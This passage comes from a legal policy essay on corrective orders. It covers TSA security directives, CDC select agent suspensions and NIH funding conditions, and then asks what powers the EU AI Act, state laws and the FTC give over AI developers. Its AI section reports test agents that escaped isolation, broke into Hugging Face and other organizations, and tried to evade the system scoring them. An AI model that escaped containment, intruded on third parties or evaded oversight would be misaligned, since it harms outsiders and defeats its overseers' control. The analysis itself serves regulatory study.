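Companies have a financial stake in whether TSA renews a directive or issues a rule. The statute requires TSA to consider whether a regulation's costs are excessive for the security gained, but the court held that this duty does not apply to directives. TSA estimated that its proposed rule would cost freight railways about $100 million a year, though they were already spending much of that to comply with the directives.

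### The airport amendment of March 2023

In August 2022 TSA proposed adding cybersecurity measures to the security programmes of certain large airports and received hundreds of comments. It withdrew the proposal in November for "further discussion" and held more calls with the industry. On 7 March 2023 it issued largely the same measures as an emergency amendment for certain airports and airlines. Airports had 30 days to list their critical systems and 90 days to submit a plan for protecting them, and they had to assess the plan's effectiveness every year.

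The text of the requirements is secret, but DHS's *Recommendation Regarding Emergency Action in Aviation* (2024) describes them as performance-based and similar to those for pipelines and railways. TSA had apparently learned from the pipeline directives and did not repeat the detailed instructions of July 2021.

The threat to aviation was real. Judge Rao (2026), in *Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration*, mentions ransomware attacks on aviation suppliers, a spying campaign against several American airports and airlines by hackers linked to a foreign state, and attacks on airport websites by pro-Russian groups. However, seven months had passed since the first proposal, and the public record does not explain why the measures could wait for more discussion in November but not for comments in March. The government also gave the court classified evidence, which may have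 been more persuasive.

The board that runs Spokane's airport, in Washington State, asked TSA to reconsider and then sued. The D.C. Circuit rejected its case on 20 January 2026. Spokane argued that Congress had never explicitly authorised TSA to regulate cybersecurity. The court held that TSA's general duty to address threats to aviation security covers cyberattacks, and that another statute specifically requires the agency to review the threat they pose. Spokane also objected to the cost and to needing approval for changes to its plan. The court found TSA's choices reasonable given the threat, and noted that an airport could make improvements without approval if they did not conflict with its existing programme.

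Spokane might have had a better argument about procedure. It told the court that the oversight board had never ratified the amendment. DHS says ratification was unnecessary because TSA had acted under its own regulation, not the emergency statute. TSA consulted the board anyway, and on 20 April 2023 the board agreed that there was an emergency, but called this a recommendation rather than a ratification.

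The judges refused to consider the point because nobody had raised it with TSA first. Rao observed that if Spokane had done so, TSA could have asked for ratification at the April meeting. The question remains open, and companies have learned to put every objection in their petition to the agency.

### When TSA must ask the public

A different group of airports had already won a case about an ordinary amendment. TSA feared that airport workers who could enter secure areas without screening might smuggle weapons onto aircraft. In October 2020 it proposed that large airports search workers at random and buy equipment to detect explosives. It asked only the airports for comments, as its regulation on programme amendments provides. About 170 airport operators replied, nearly all with concerns, and many thought TSA should do the searches itself. TSA made few changes and adopted the amendment in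 April 2023.

On 22 August 2025, the D.C. Circuit struck down a TSA amendment that required airports to search their workers. In *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration*, Chief Judge Srinivasan (2025) held that an amendment creating new duties for airports across the country is a rule, so the Administrative Procedure Act required TSA to consult the public. TSA's own regulation could not exempt it from that law. TSA had argued that the amendment mainly affected airports, but it also affected the workers, whose views TSA had not sought.

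The court left two quicker routes open. TSA could still try to show good cause for skipping public comment, although it had not claimed good cause in this case and would have struggled to show it after taking nearly three years. The court also did not decide whether TSA can use its own procedure to amend a single airport's programme, so an agency may be able to change one company's document after consulting only that company.

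The reasoning in *Billings* would also have helped Spokane. If TSA's regulation on ordinary amendments does not exempt it from seeking public comment, its regulation on emergency amendments presumably does not either. TSA could then impose an emergency amendment on the whole industry only with good cause or under the emergency statute, which requires ratification.

The court recognized that ending the searches at once could be dangerous, so it left the amendment in force until TSA either adopted a proper rule or decided that it did not need one. In the meantime, the airports still had to search their workers even though they had won the case. The court also told TSA to report its progress every 60 days.

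### How long an emergency can last

One day before the *Billings* decision, the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for TSA in the *Grand Trunk* case. Two freight railways owned by the Canadian company CN had challenged cybersecurity directives that TSA first issued in October 2022 and kept reissuing. They argued that an emergency is a sudden event, such as a flood, not a threat that lasts for years. Two railway associations supported them and complained that the constant renewals shut railways out of the rulemaking process, according to Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*.

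The judges acknowledged that CN's view had "intuitive appeal" but read the statute more broadly. The statute requires TSA to determine that it must act immediately, but doesn't specify how long the danger may have existed. The court noted that presidents have kept some national emergencies in effect for decades, including one over Iran since 1979. TSA had also updated its intelligence with each renewal, and the oversight board had repeatedly ratified the directives.

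This reading is plausible, and a railway that an enemy could attack at any moment does need protection now. But the reading leaves very little to force TSA to finish a permanent rule. Hostile governments will probably always be trying to break into American networks, so the emergency may never end. The judges noted that directives are probably the wrong way to set up elaborate permanent programmes and were reassured by TSA's promise to write a rule, but they set no deadline for it.

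### Secrecy

The government gave the judges classified material in both the railway and the Spokane cases. Both courts relied only on public information, so they did not settle whether TSA could defend an order with secret evidence alone. This matters to companies because they cannot easily answer evidence they have not seen.

TSA may withhold information whose release would harm transportation security, but Congress has barred it from using this power to hide its mistakes, avoid embarrassment, restrict competition or keep information from congressional committees entitled to it. In *Billings*, TSA argued that public comment would have been of little use because the agency would probably have kept the details secret anyway. The court did not accept this as a reason to skip public comment.

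TSA has published later versions of the pipeline directives, including *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024). The performance-based approach probably made publication easier, because the directive sets out the results that companies must achieve, while the details that would help an attacker are in each company's confidential plan.

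## Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

An American laboratory may hold certain pathogens and toxins, called select agents, only if it registers with the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme. Like TSA, it makes each organization write its own security procedures, but its regulations contain no process for amending those procedures. It gets them changed mainly by stopping a laboratory's work, or threatening to, until the laboratory corrects the fault. Ortega treats the programme as one of the models for an AI incident regime.

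### Registration and the three plans

The regulation *Select Agents and Toxins* (eCFR) lists organisms and poisons, from Ebola virus to ricin. A laboratory's registration lasts up to three years and covers one location and specific agents and activities. The laboratory must get approval before changing the location, agents or activities. The FBI checks everyone who will have access to the agents, and the laboratory must appoint a "responsible official" with the authority to make it comply.

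Each laboratory must also write three plans. The security plan covers who may enter, how staff track stocks and how they protect their computers. It must be based on an assessment of that site's risks. The biosafety plan covers protective equipment, containment and disinfection. The incident response plan sets out what staff should do after a theft, a spill, a fire or a power cut.

The laboratory must test these plans in a drill every year. It must also review each one after any incident and revise it "as necessary". The laboratory must therefore correct a bad procedure even without an order, but it decides what is necessary unless an inspector disagrees. Inspectors may arrive without notice and copy any relevant records.

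A laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release of an agent. A release includes a spill outside the containment equipment, even if nobody falls ill. The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, none of which caused illness, according to its report for that year. The 230 registered organizations submitted 83 of these reports. The other 190 came from unregistered organizations, such as hospital laboratories that find a dangerous organism in a patient's sample. Releases at unregistered organizations accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release. The programme cannot use its strongest sanction, suspending a registration, against these organizations because they are not registered.

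### How a suspension becomes a correction

The programme can suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration if the laboratory breaks the rules or, even without a violation, if doing so is "necessary to protect public health and safety". The laboratory must then immediately stop using the agents and secure them. It has 30 days to appeal in writing to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the regulation has no provision for resuming work during the appeal.

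Suspending everything is a crude response to a fault in one room. An internal review, CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, found that the division's enforcement options were limited and hard to scale to what its inspectors found. It recommended grading faults by severity. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* later set out a graded list:

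| Measure | When the programme uses it | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | Several serious or repeated faults | It continues while the laboratory follows a plan with deadlines |
| Immediate action letter | A danger that a quick change or a partial stop can contain | Some may stop, and the laboratory must meet listed conditions by a deadline |
| Suspension | An imminent danger | It all stops, though the laboratory may keep its stocks in secure storage |
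| Revocation | The laboratory cannot or will not meet the rules | The laboratory loses its registration |

An immediate action letter is a corrective order in the ordinary sense because it can require a change in how people work. The programme might send one to a laboratory whose exhaust filters had failed their tests. A corrective action plan is officially voluntary, but a laboratory that declines one has 30 days to fix everything or face suspension or revocation.

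The programme seldom uses the harsher measures. It suspended or revoked no registrations in 2024, and two laboratories were on corrective action plans, one of them since 2020. The Federal Select Agent Program's summary for 2025 records two immediate action notices, which took an average of six working days to reach the laboratory. The harsher measures may be rare because most laboratories comply, as the programme believes, or because the threat of suspension usually works. Inspectors may also be missing problems, as they did at Texas A&M University.

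### Texas A&M University, 2006 to 2008

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M caught *Brucella*, a bacterium that mainly infects livestock, while cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to infectious aerosols. Two months later the university learned that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. It reported neither incident to the CDC at the time. The Sunshine Project, a campaign group in Austin, found out by requesting the university's records under freedom of information law.

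The university reported the *Brucella* infection in April 2007, a year after confirming it. Officials said they had believed they had to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure. That might explain why they did not report the Q fever exposures, but the *Brucella* case was a confirmed illness.

The CDC stopped Texas A&M's work in two steps, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). It halted work with *Brucella* on 20 April 2007. On 30 June, after inspecting the laboratory and reading the university's answers, it halted work with all select agents. It doubted that the university had adequate plans to keep unauthorized people out and monitor its workers' health. The second order affected five laboratories and 120 employees, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *CDC Temporarily Halts Bioterrorism Research at Texas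 A&M* (2007). The CDC had never issued such a broad suspension before.

The CDC sent 18 investigators to Texas A&M in late July and issued a 21-page report on 31 August. CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) lists the main findings. Unapproved people had gained access to select agents at least seven times, and three vials were missing. The aerosol chamber opened directly into the laboratory. The biosafety manuals did not adequately describe the risks of the agents, and the security plan was not based on an assessment of the site. The university had not properly documented its corrections after earlier inspections.

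In August the halt order became a corrective order. The CDC had told the university in June to stop, without giving it a complete list of what to repair. It now said that the ban would continue until the university had dealt with every problem in the report and investigators had returned to check. The head of the university called the report a "road map to full compliance", according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M chief vows to fix biodefense lab problems*.

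The university hoped to restart by the end of 2007, but in December the CDC refused and gave no date, according to American School & University's *Texas A&M can't resume biodefense experiments* (2007). The order set no deadline for the CDC, so its staff could keep 120 people waiting without having to justify each additional month.

In February 2008 Texas A&M University agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty for breaking the select agent rules. The penalty could have exceeded $6 million, because the health department's inspector general alleged more than a dozen violations, each with a maximum penalty of $500,000. According to HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, one allegation was that the responsible official had not ensured that staff corrected faults found in annual inspections. Work was still suspended when the university settled. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million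 for lab safety lapses* reported that the university expected the CDC's inspectors in early March, so the full suspension lasted at least eight months.

The suspension probably did more than the fine to change the laboratory, because paying the fine did not let anyone go back to work. The suspension also stopped the work of researchers who had nothing to do with the accidents. The CDC could defend this because bad access controls and training records affected the whole operation. But a university that sees five laboratories close over one late report might decide not to report its next accident. Texas A&M had already failed to report for a year before an outside group exposed it.

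### Fort Detrick, 2019 to 2020

The Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, lost permission to work with select agents although nobody there had fallen ill. In May 2018 a flood wrecked the steam plant that sterilized its wastewater. The laboratory replaced the plant with a chemical system that required staff to follow new procedures.

In June 2019, CDC inspectors found mechanical problems with the chemical system and workers who were not following the rules. Some had not had the regular retraining required for high-containment work. One worker had repeatedly stepped partway into a room without breathing protection while colleagues were working on a monkey. In July the CDC ordered the laboratory to stop work with select agents. The Army said no dangerous material had escaped.

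The order interrupted research on Ebola and on the bacteria that cause plague and tularemia. The laboratory had to retrain its staff, repair the wastewater system and revise its procedures. The CDC let it resume some work in November 2019 and restored its full registration at the end of March 2020, about eight months after the order.

An interruption of that length can delay a biology laboratory's research by more than the months lost, because a team that has infected animals to test a vaccine cannot pause the disease until November and may have to repeat the experiment. The laboratory was also one of the country's main defences against new diseases, and it regained its full registration only after the Covid-19 pandemic had begun. But the virus that causes Covid-19 is not a select agent, so the suspension did not directly prohibit work on it.

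The CDC was still right to act without waiting for an infection. Wastewater treatment is one of the last barriers between a high-containment laboratory and the surrounding area, and the inspectors had found faults in both the equipment and how people used it. Restarting in stages was also an improvement on the Texas A&M case, where the university could not resume its work in stages.

### Live anthrax from government laboratories

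In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta was testing a faster way to identify anthrax bacteria. Its staff treated samples with acid to kill the bacteria, put a little of the treated material on plates and saw nothing grow in 24 hours. They then sent samples to other CDC laboratories whose workers did not wear the protective equipment needed for live anthrax. Staff happened to leave the test plates in the incubator about a week longer than planned, and bacteria grew on one. The CDC had potentially exposed dozens of its own employees, though none became ill.

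The CDC's director closed the laboratory and in July stopped all the agency's high-containment laboratories from sending out biological material. He was also responding to another mistake, in which CDC staff had contaminated a mild flu sample with a deadly strain and shipped it. Each laboratory had to pass a safety inspection before it could resume (Grens, *CDC Lab Resumes After Safety Lapses*). The first to do so was a tuberculosis laboratory that had handled more than 500 specimens the previous year. It resumed on 24 July (Russ, 2014, *CDC resumes tuberculosis lab transfers halted after anthrax mishap*).

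This was a manager's decision about his own staff, not a regulator's order to an outsider, so he did not have to worry about statutory grounds or an appeal. The agency at fault was also one of the programme's two regulators, so Department of Agriculture staff inspected the laboratory instead. This arrangement raises questions about independence.

A second, much larger failure came to light in May 2015, when a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had sent out as dead. Dugway used radiation to kill the spores and then tested part of each batch. The Defense Department discovered that it had been sending live spores for more than ten years, to nearly 200 laboratories in the United States and abroad. More than half the batches still in Dugway's stock contained live spores. In September the Secretary of the Army halted work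 with dangerous agents at nine military laboratories while they reviewed their procedures.

An invented example shows how a batch can pass such a test. Suppose ten live spores remain after the radiation, and the laboratory tests one-twentieth of the material. Each spore has a 95% chance of being in the untested part, so the chance that the test misses all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

Most such batches would pass. Testing more of the material would help, but would use up the sample the laboratory wanted to send.

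### Proving that a sample is dead

The select agent rules had always exempted dead organisms, which cannot infect anyone, but they did not say how a laboratory should prove that its bacteria were dead. Researchers in Oakland, California, had already discovered in 2004 that their supposedly dead anthrax was alive, because the mice they injected with it died. Congress's auditors later counted 21 incidents from 2003 to 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill an agent completely.

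HHS (2017) closed this gap in a rule issued in January 2017, 20 months after the discovery at Dugway. A laboratory that wants the exemption must now follow several steps:

1. It must have data showing that its method kills the agent. If some strains are harder to kill than others, it must test the method on a tougher one.
2. It must check the treated material for survivors with a written testing protocol.
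3. The lead scientist must sign a certificate naming the method and the date, and a copy must go with every shipment.
4. The responsible official must investigate any failure. If the official cannot find the cause, or the material has already left for another location, the laboratory must tell the programme immediately.
5. The official must review the method every year and after any failure, and revise it if necessary.

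The rule is performance-based and does not prescribe a dose of radiation or a time in acid. This flexibility is useful because laboratories use dozens of agents for many purposes, and a treatment harsh enough to kill anything may also destroy the proteins a researcher wants to study. A laboratory can also ask the programme to rule that material is safe without the standard steps.

The steps address the faults in Atlanta and at Dugway. Under the first step, the Atlanta laboratory would have needed evidence that its acid treatment killed anthrax before relying on it. The rule still requires proof that material is "free of all viable select agent", which no test of a sample can strictly provide. It therefore depends on how large a safety margin the laboratory builds into its method.

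New rules followed the accidents much more slowly than the suspensions did. The CDC stopped its own shipments within a month of the 2014 exposures, but other laboratories had no new general duty until 2017. An immediate instruction that all laboratories hold shipments until they had checked their methods might have exposed Dugway's problem a year earlier.

### Conditions on research money

The government also controls laboratories through the conditions it attaches to funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has published safety guidelines for genetic engineering since 1976. The guidelines are not law, but an institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research must follow them in all its genetic engineering, including projects that NIH does not fund.

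A local committee must review the riskier experiments, and the institution must report significant accidents to the NIH within 30 days, or immediately if they are serious. If an institution breaks the NIH's guidelines, the agency may suspend or end its funding for such research, or require advance approval of each project. Requiring approval lets the agency demand specific corrections. A university with hundreds of grants has a very strong reason to comply, even though no law requires it to.

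The government can also use funding to stop a whole type of research. In October 2014, partly because of the CDC's accidents, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had money to stop voluntarily. Supporters of the pause feared that a leak of such a virus could start a pandemic. Many virologists replied that the pause also covered useful work, such as adapting the MERS virus to infect mice for vaccine tests. The NIH exempted several projects within months.

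The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department replaced it with a system of review before funding. It had worked as a halt order that specified no fixes that would let research resume. A laboratory could not regain its funding by improving its containment, because the government was still deciding which experiments were acceptable at all.

President Trump also used federal funding as leverage in Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended such funding in the United States until the White House science office wrote a new policy. "Gain of function" here means making a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. The order also called for new grant terms that would hold institutions responsible for their researchers' violations, with a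 possible ban of up to five years from federal life-science grants.

The NIH told its grant holders to identify affected projects by 30 June 2025 and then asked for dozens to stop, including some on tuberculosis. The science office had 120 days to write the policy and missed the September deadline, so the temporary halt was in force without the rules that were supposed to end it, much as TSA's pipeline directives outlasted their emergency. The order also defined the forbidden work so broadly that scientists could not always tell whether an experiment was covered.

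### Work that falls between the two powers

Registration and funding conditions cover different laboratories, and each misses some that the other reaches:

| | Select agent registration | Conditions on federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Almost anyone holding a listed agent | Institutions that accept the money |
| What it covers | Work with agents on the list | Whatever the grant terms specify |
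| How it forces a change | Suspends work until the laboratory corrects the fault | Withholds money or requires advance approval |
| What it misses | Organisms that are not on the list | Laboratories that do not need the money |

The programme's power depends on which pathogens are on the list of select agents, and that list changes. *Brucella* was among the agents that laboratories most often registered in 2024, but the government removed its three listed species in January 2025. This frees researchers from expensive controls on a bacterium that already circulates among animals. But if a worker caught *Brucella* today the way the worker at Texas A&M did, the university would not have to tell the programme, and the programme could not suspend the university's work.

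New organisms can fall outside the list too. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the original Covid-19 virus with the spike protein of the Omicron variant. The result killed eight of ten infected mice, while the original virus killed all the mice infected with it. The list includes hybrids of the Covid-19 virus and the 2003 SARS virus, but not hybrids of two Covid-19 strains. The university said that it had paid for the experiments itself and so did not need the NIH's prior approval. Its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved them. Boston is unusual in requiring the city's permission for such work.

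A private company that takes no federal research money may fall under neither regulator. In December 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse and found an unlicensed laboratory inside. It belonged to a company that sold medical tests, and it held about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of diseases including HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. The CDC found no select agents, so the select agent programme had no registration to suspend or violation to punish. Local officials eventually used their own health and safety powers to clear the building.

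The 2025 executive order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for dangerous research conducted without federal funding, and directed them to propose legislation wherever the government lacked the necessary authority.

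## What the law now lets governments require of AI developers

No American statute requires an AI developer to obtain a licence or have its safety framework approved. Officials therefore cannot suspend a developer's registration, as the CDC could at Texas A&M, or amend an approved programme, as TSA can with airlines. The European Union (EU) comes closest to having the power to correct a developer's procedures, but that power has gaps.

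Even the law on halting AI systems is limited. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully explains when the system may run again. This gap matters for corrections too, because conditions for restarting can lead to changes in procedures, as the CDC's did at Texas A&M.

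### The EU's powers

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who are mostly frontier developers. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep their models secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They must also report possible corrective measures, so they are the first to propose a fix.

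The Commission can then investigate. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it demand documents and other information. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets officials demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the weights and the computers that host the model.

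The power to get something changed is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. The Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

| What the Commission may request | What else it needs first |
|---|---|
| Compliance with articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU | Nothing |
| Measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation of the model that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level |
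| Restricting the model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it | Nothing |

These requests are in effect corrective orders, because a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The first row of the table does not mention article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk, security and incidents. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking those duties, but it apparently has to evaluate the model before requesting a specific repair. It needs no evaluation to request that the developer withdraw the model. The text therefore seems to require more evidence for the milder measure than for the harsher one, although the words "necessary and appropriate" should discourage the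 Commission from requesting withdrawal over a fault that the developer could quickly fix.

In the hypothetical escape, the AI Office could quickly demand the developer's network logs. But an evaluation of the model might show only that the agent was good at breaking into computers, and miss the actual fault, a badly configured connection. Withdrawal would not help either, because a model under test may not be on the market. The AI Office would do better to discuss the developer's internal testing and procedures in the "structured dialogue" that article 92 allows. If the developer offered to change its network during a dialogue under article 93, the Commission could make that commitment binding. The NRC did much the same after Three Mile Island, when it turned plant owners' letters into orders.

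Article 94 gives developers procedural rights borrowed from EU product safety law. The Commission must give them at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent. Before imposing a fine, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations.

The July 2026 procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. The rules' only example is keeping a model off the market, but the wording allows other measures, such as closing a network connection. A developer could object that the Act authorized the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, not to give itself a new emergency power.

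### Updating a framework under the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for the Commission in 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Developers that have not signed must show that they comply in some other way.

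Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer must reassess its safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework is no longer adequate. The chapter gives serious incidents and near misses as examples, including those involving similar models from other companies. The developer must then update the framework without undue delay and send the new version to the AI Office.

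The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and fifteen for some other harms. The developer's report must include a root cause analysis, which would help officials judge whether the proposed repair addresses the fault.

As with the select agent laboratories, however, the developer decides what changes its review requires. The AI Office can object that an updated framework is still too weak, and the Commission can consider a broken commitment when setting a fine, but the code does not let officials add a missing procedure to the framework themselves.

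### What the Commission has done so far

Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed many duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which came into force on 2 August.

Within weeks, the AI Office used its power to demand information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU and saw the process first-hand. One set of requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use.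 Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

By then the Commission had two real escapes to consider. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents, which it had meant to isolate. The agents found a way to communicate with each other and reached the internet, and some 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents, as Perez recounts. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests.

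OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to officials cited in The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the AI Office had sent the companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports that she admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that developers did not always know what their agents were doing. A duty to report incidents will therefore miss any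 that the developer has not noticed.

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported no further step in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has used its power to ask questions, but there is no public sign that it has requested a change under article 93.

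A dispute over what the Act covers may limit its use. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both escapes happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that it does not apply. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply to testing itself, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

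The official's reading makes practical sense, because an exemption for tests exists to protect research that stays in the laboratory. But it is hard to support from the wording, which depends on whether the model is on sale, not on where it causes harm. The Commission has a better argument, which is that developers must notify it while they are still developing one of the most advanced models, so some of the Act's duties apply before release. If the lawyers are right, the EU's power would cover a model that customers use but not the test network where the accident happened.

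### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

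California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to assess developers.

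None of the three laws expressly lets an official rewrite a developer's framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, noted that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for developers' safety plans. The enacted law kept that approach. If a developer promises in its framework that a second engineer will check every network change, California can penalize it for skipping the check, but the state has no promise to enforce if the developer left network changes out of the framework.

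Developers can also change their commitments. In California, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and explain why. After an accident, it could add commitments or drop one it had found hard to keep. Having to explain the change publicly discourages developers from dropping commitments, but the penalty for breaking them gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less, as the NRC's enforcement of nuclear plant owners' written commitments did.

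Developers may not have to report the incident itself. An earlier version of SB 53 covered any loss of control over a model that damaged property, but the enacted law covers only losses of control that cause death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The hypothetical escape, in which an agent copied some files, would probably not qualify. The attack on Hugging Face might have qualified, but only because the agents also tried to evade the system scoring them. Even this is uncertain because they were taking part in a test.

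Outside audits could show whether a developer keeps its promises. A California Assembly committee proposed annual audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing SB 53. According to CSIS, California and New York now ask only whether a developer used outside assessors, whereas Illinois requires outside assessment. Even if an auditor found that nobody had checked the network settings for a year, the finding would not oblige the developer to adopt a particular remedy.

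SB 1047, a much stronger California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a state agency for frontier models and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Later bills dropped the shutdown requirement.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the lighter approach on the grounds that developers hold much of the technical expertise and that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies. The disclosures should also give legislators better evidence for later laws. The argument about expertise is strong, as TSA's password rule for pipelines showed, but it is a better reason to let developers draft their own procedures than to deny the state any power to reject them. TSA now lets pipeline companies write their own plans and still decides whether to approve them.

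### Security orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no special authority over AI safety, but it enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. For more than twenty years, it has used this ban against companies with poor data security. A company deceives its customers if it promises better security than it provides. Poor security may also be unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

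Companies usually settle with the FTC, and the settlement becomes an order that typically lasts 20 years. The company must run a written security programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years. The FTC obtained such an order in 2019 against Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had failed to install a software patch, after hackers stole the records of about 147 million people. Equifax's board also had to certify each year that the company was complying. In 2020 the FTC directly changed how engineers work at the video-call company Zoom by requiring it to check software updates for security flaws before releasing them.

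FTC orders are the nearest American equivalent to a corrective order for an AI developer. They can require changes to procedures throughout a company, and an outside assessor inspects the company so that the FTC doesn't have to. But they generally follow a long investigation, and the FTC must show that the company broke the law, whereas the NRC can act on a danger discovered at another company's plant.

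LabMD, a medical testing company in Atlanta, refused to settle with the FTC. One of its employees had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with information on 9,300 patients. A security firm found the file in 2008, and the FTC brought its case in 2013. In 2016, after LabMD had stopped operating, the agency ordered it to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

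In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down an FTC order because it did not tell LabMD to do, or stop doing, anything specific. The court reasoned that if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, the agency's expert would say a reasonable security programme needed a certain safeguard, and LabMD's expert would disagree. The order would not settle the question, so a judge who punished LabMD would be inventing the requirement afterwards. A judge who kept adding safeguards this way would end up managing the company's security.

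The FTC could still act against poor security after *LabMD*, because the court assumed that poor security can be an unfair practice, but the wording of its orders became more important. The FTC has since written more specific requirements into its orders and demanded more evidence from outside assessors. In the hypothetical escape, an order to "keep agents reasonably contained" would be vulnerable to challenge. A performance-based order that no agent under test may reach a machine outside the test network would give a judge a definite requirement to check.

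The ruling binds lower courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a large AI developer based elsewhere could bring its case to the same appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit in Atlanta. A company can challenge an FTC order in any federal circuit where it does business, and a large AI developer does business in all of them.

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law. It confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could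 lead to changes in how it designs its models.

State transparency laws may help the FTC here. California requires developers to publish what they do to prevent catastrophes, and a developer that publishes a false description may be deceiving its customers. Harm to outsiders is harder for the FTC to address, because the agency would have to explain why a break-in at another company, whose customers had never dealt with the developer, counts as an injury to consumers.

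### Rectification orders in China

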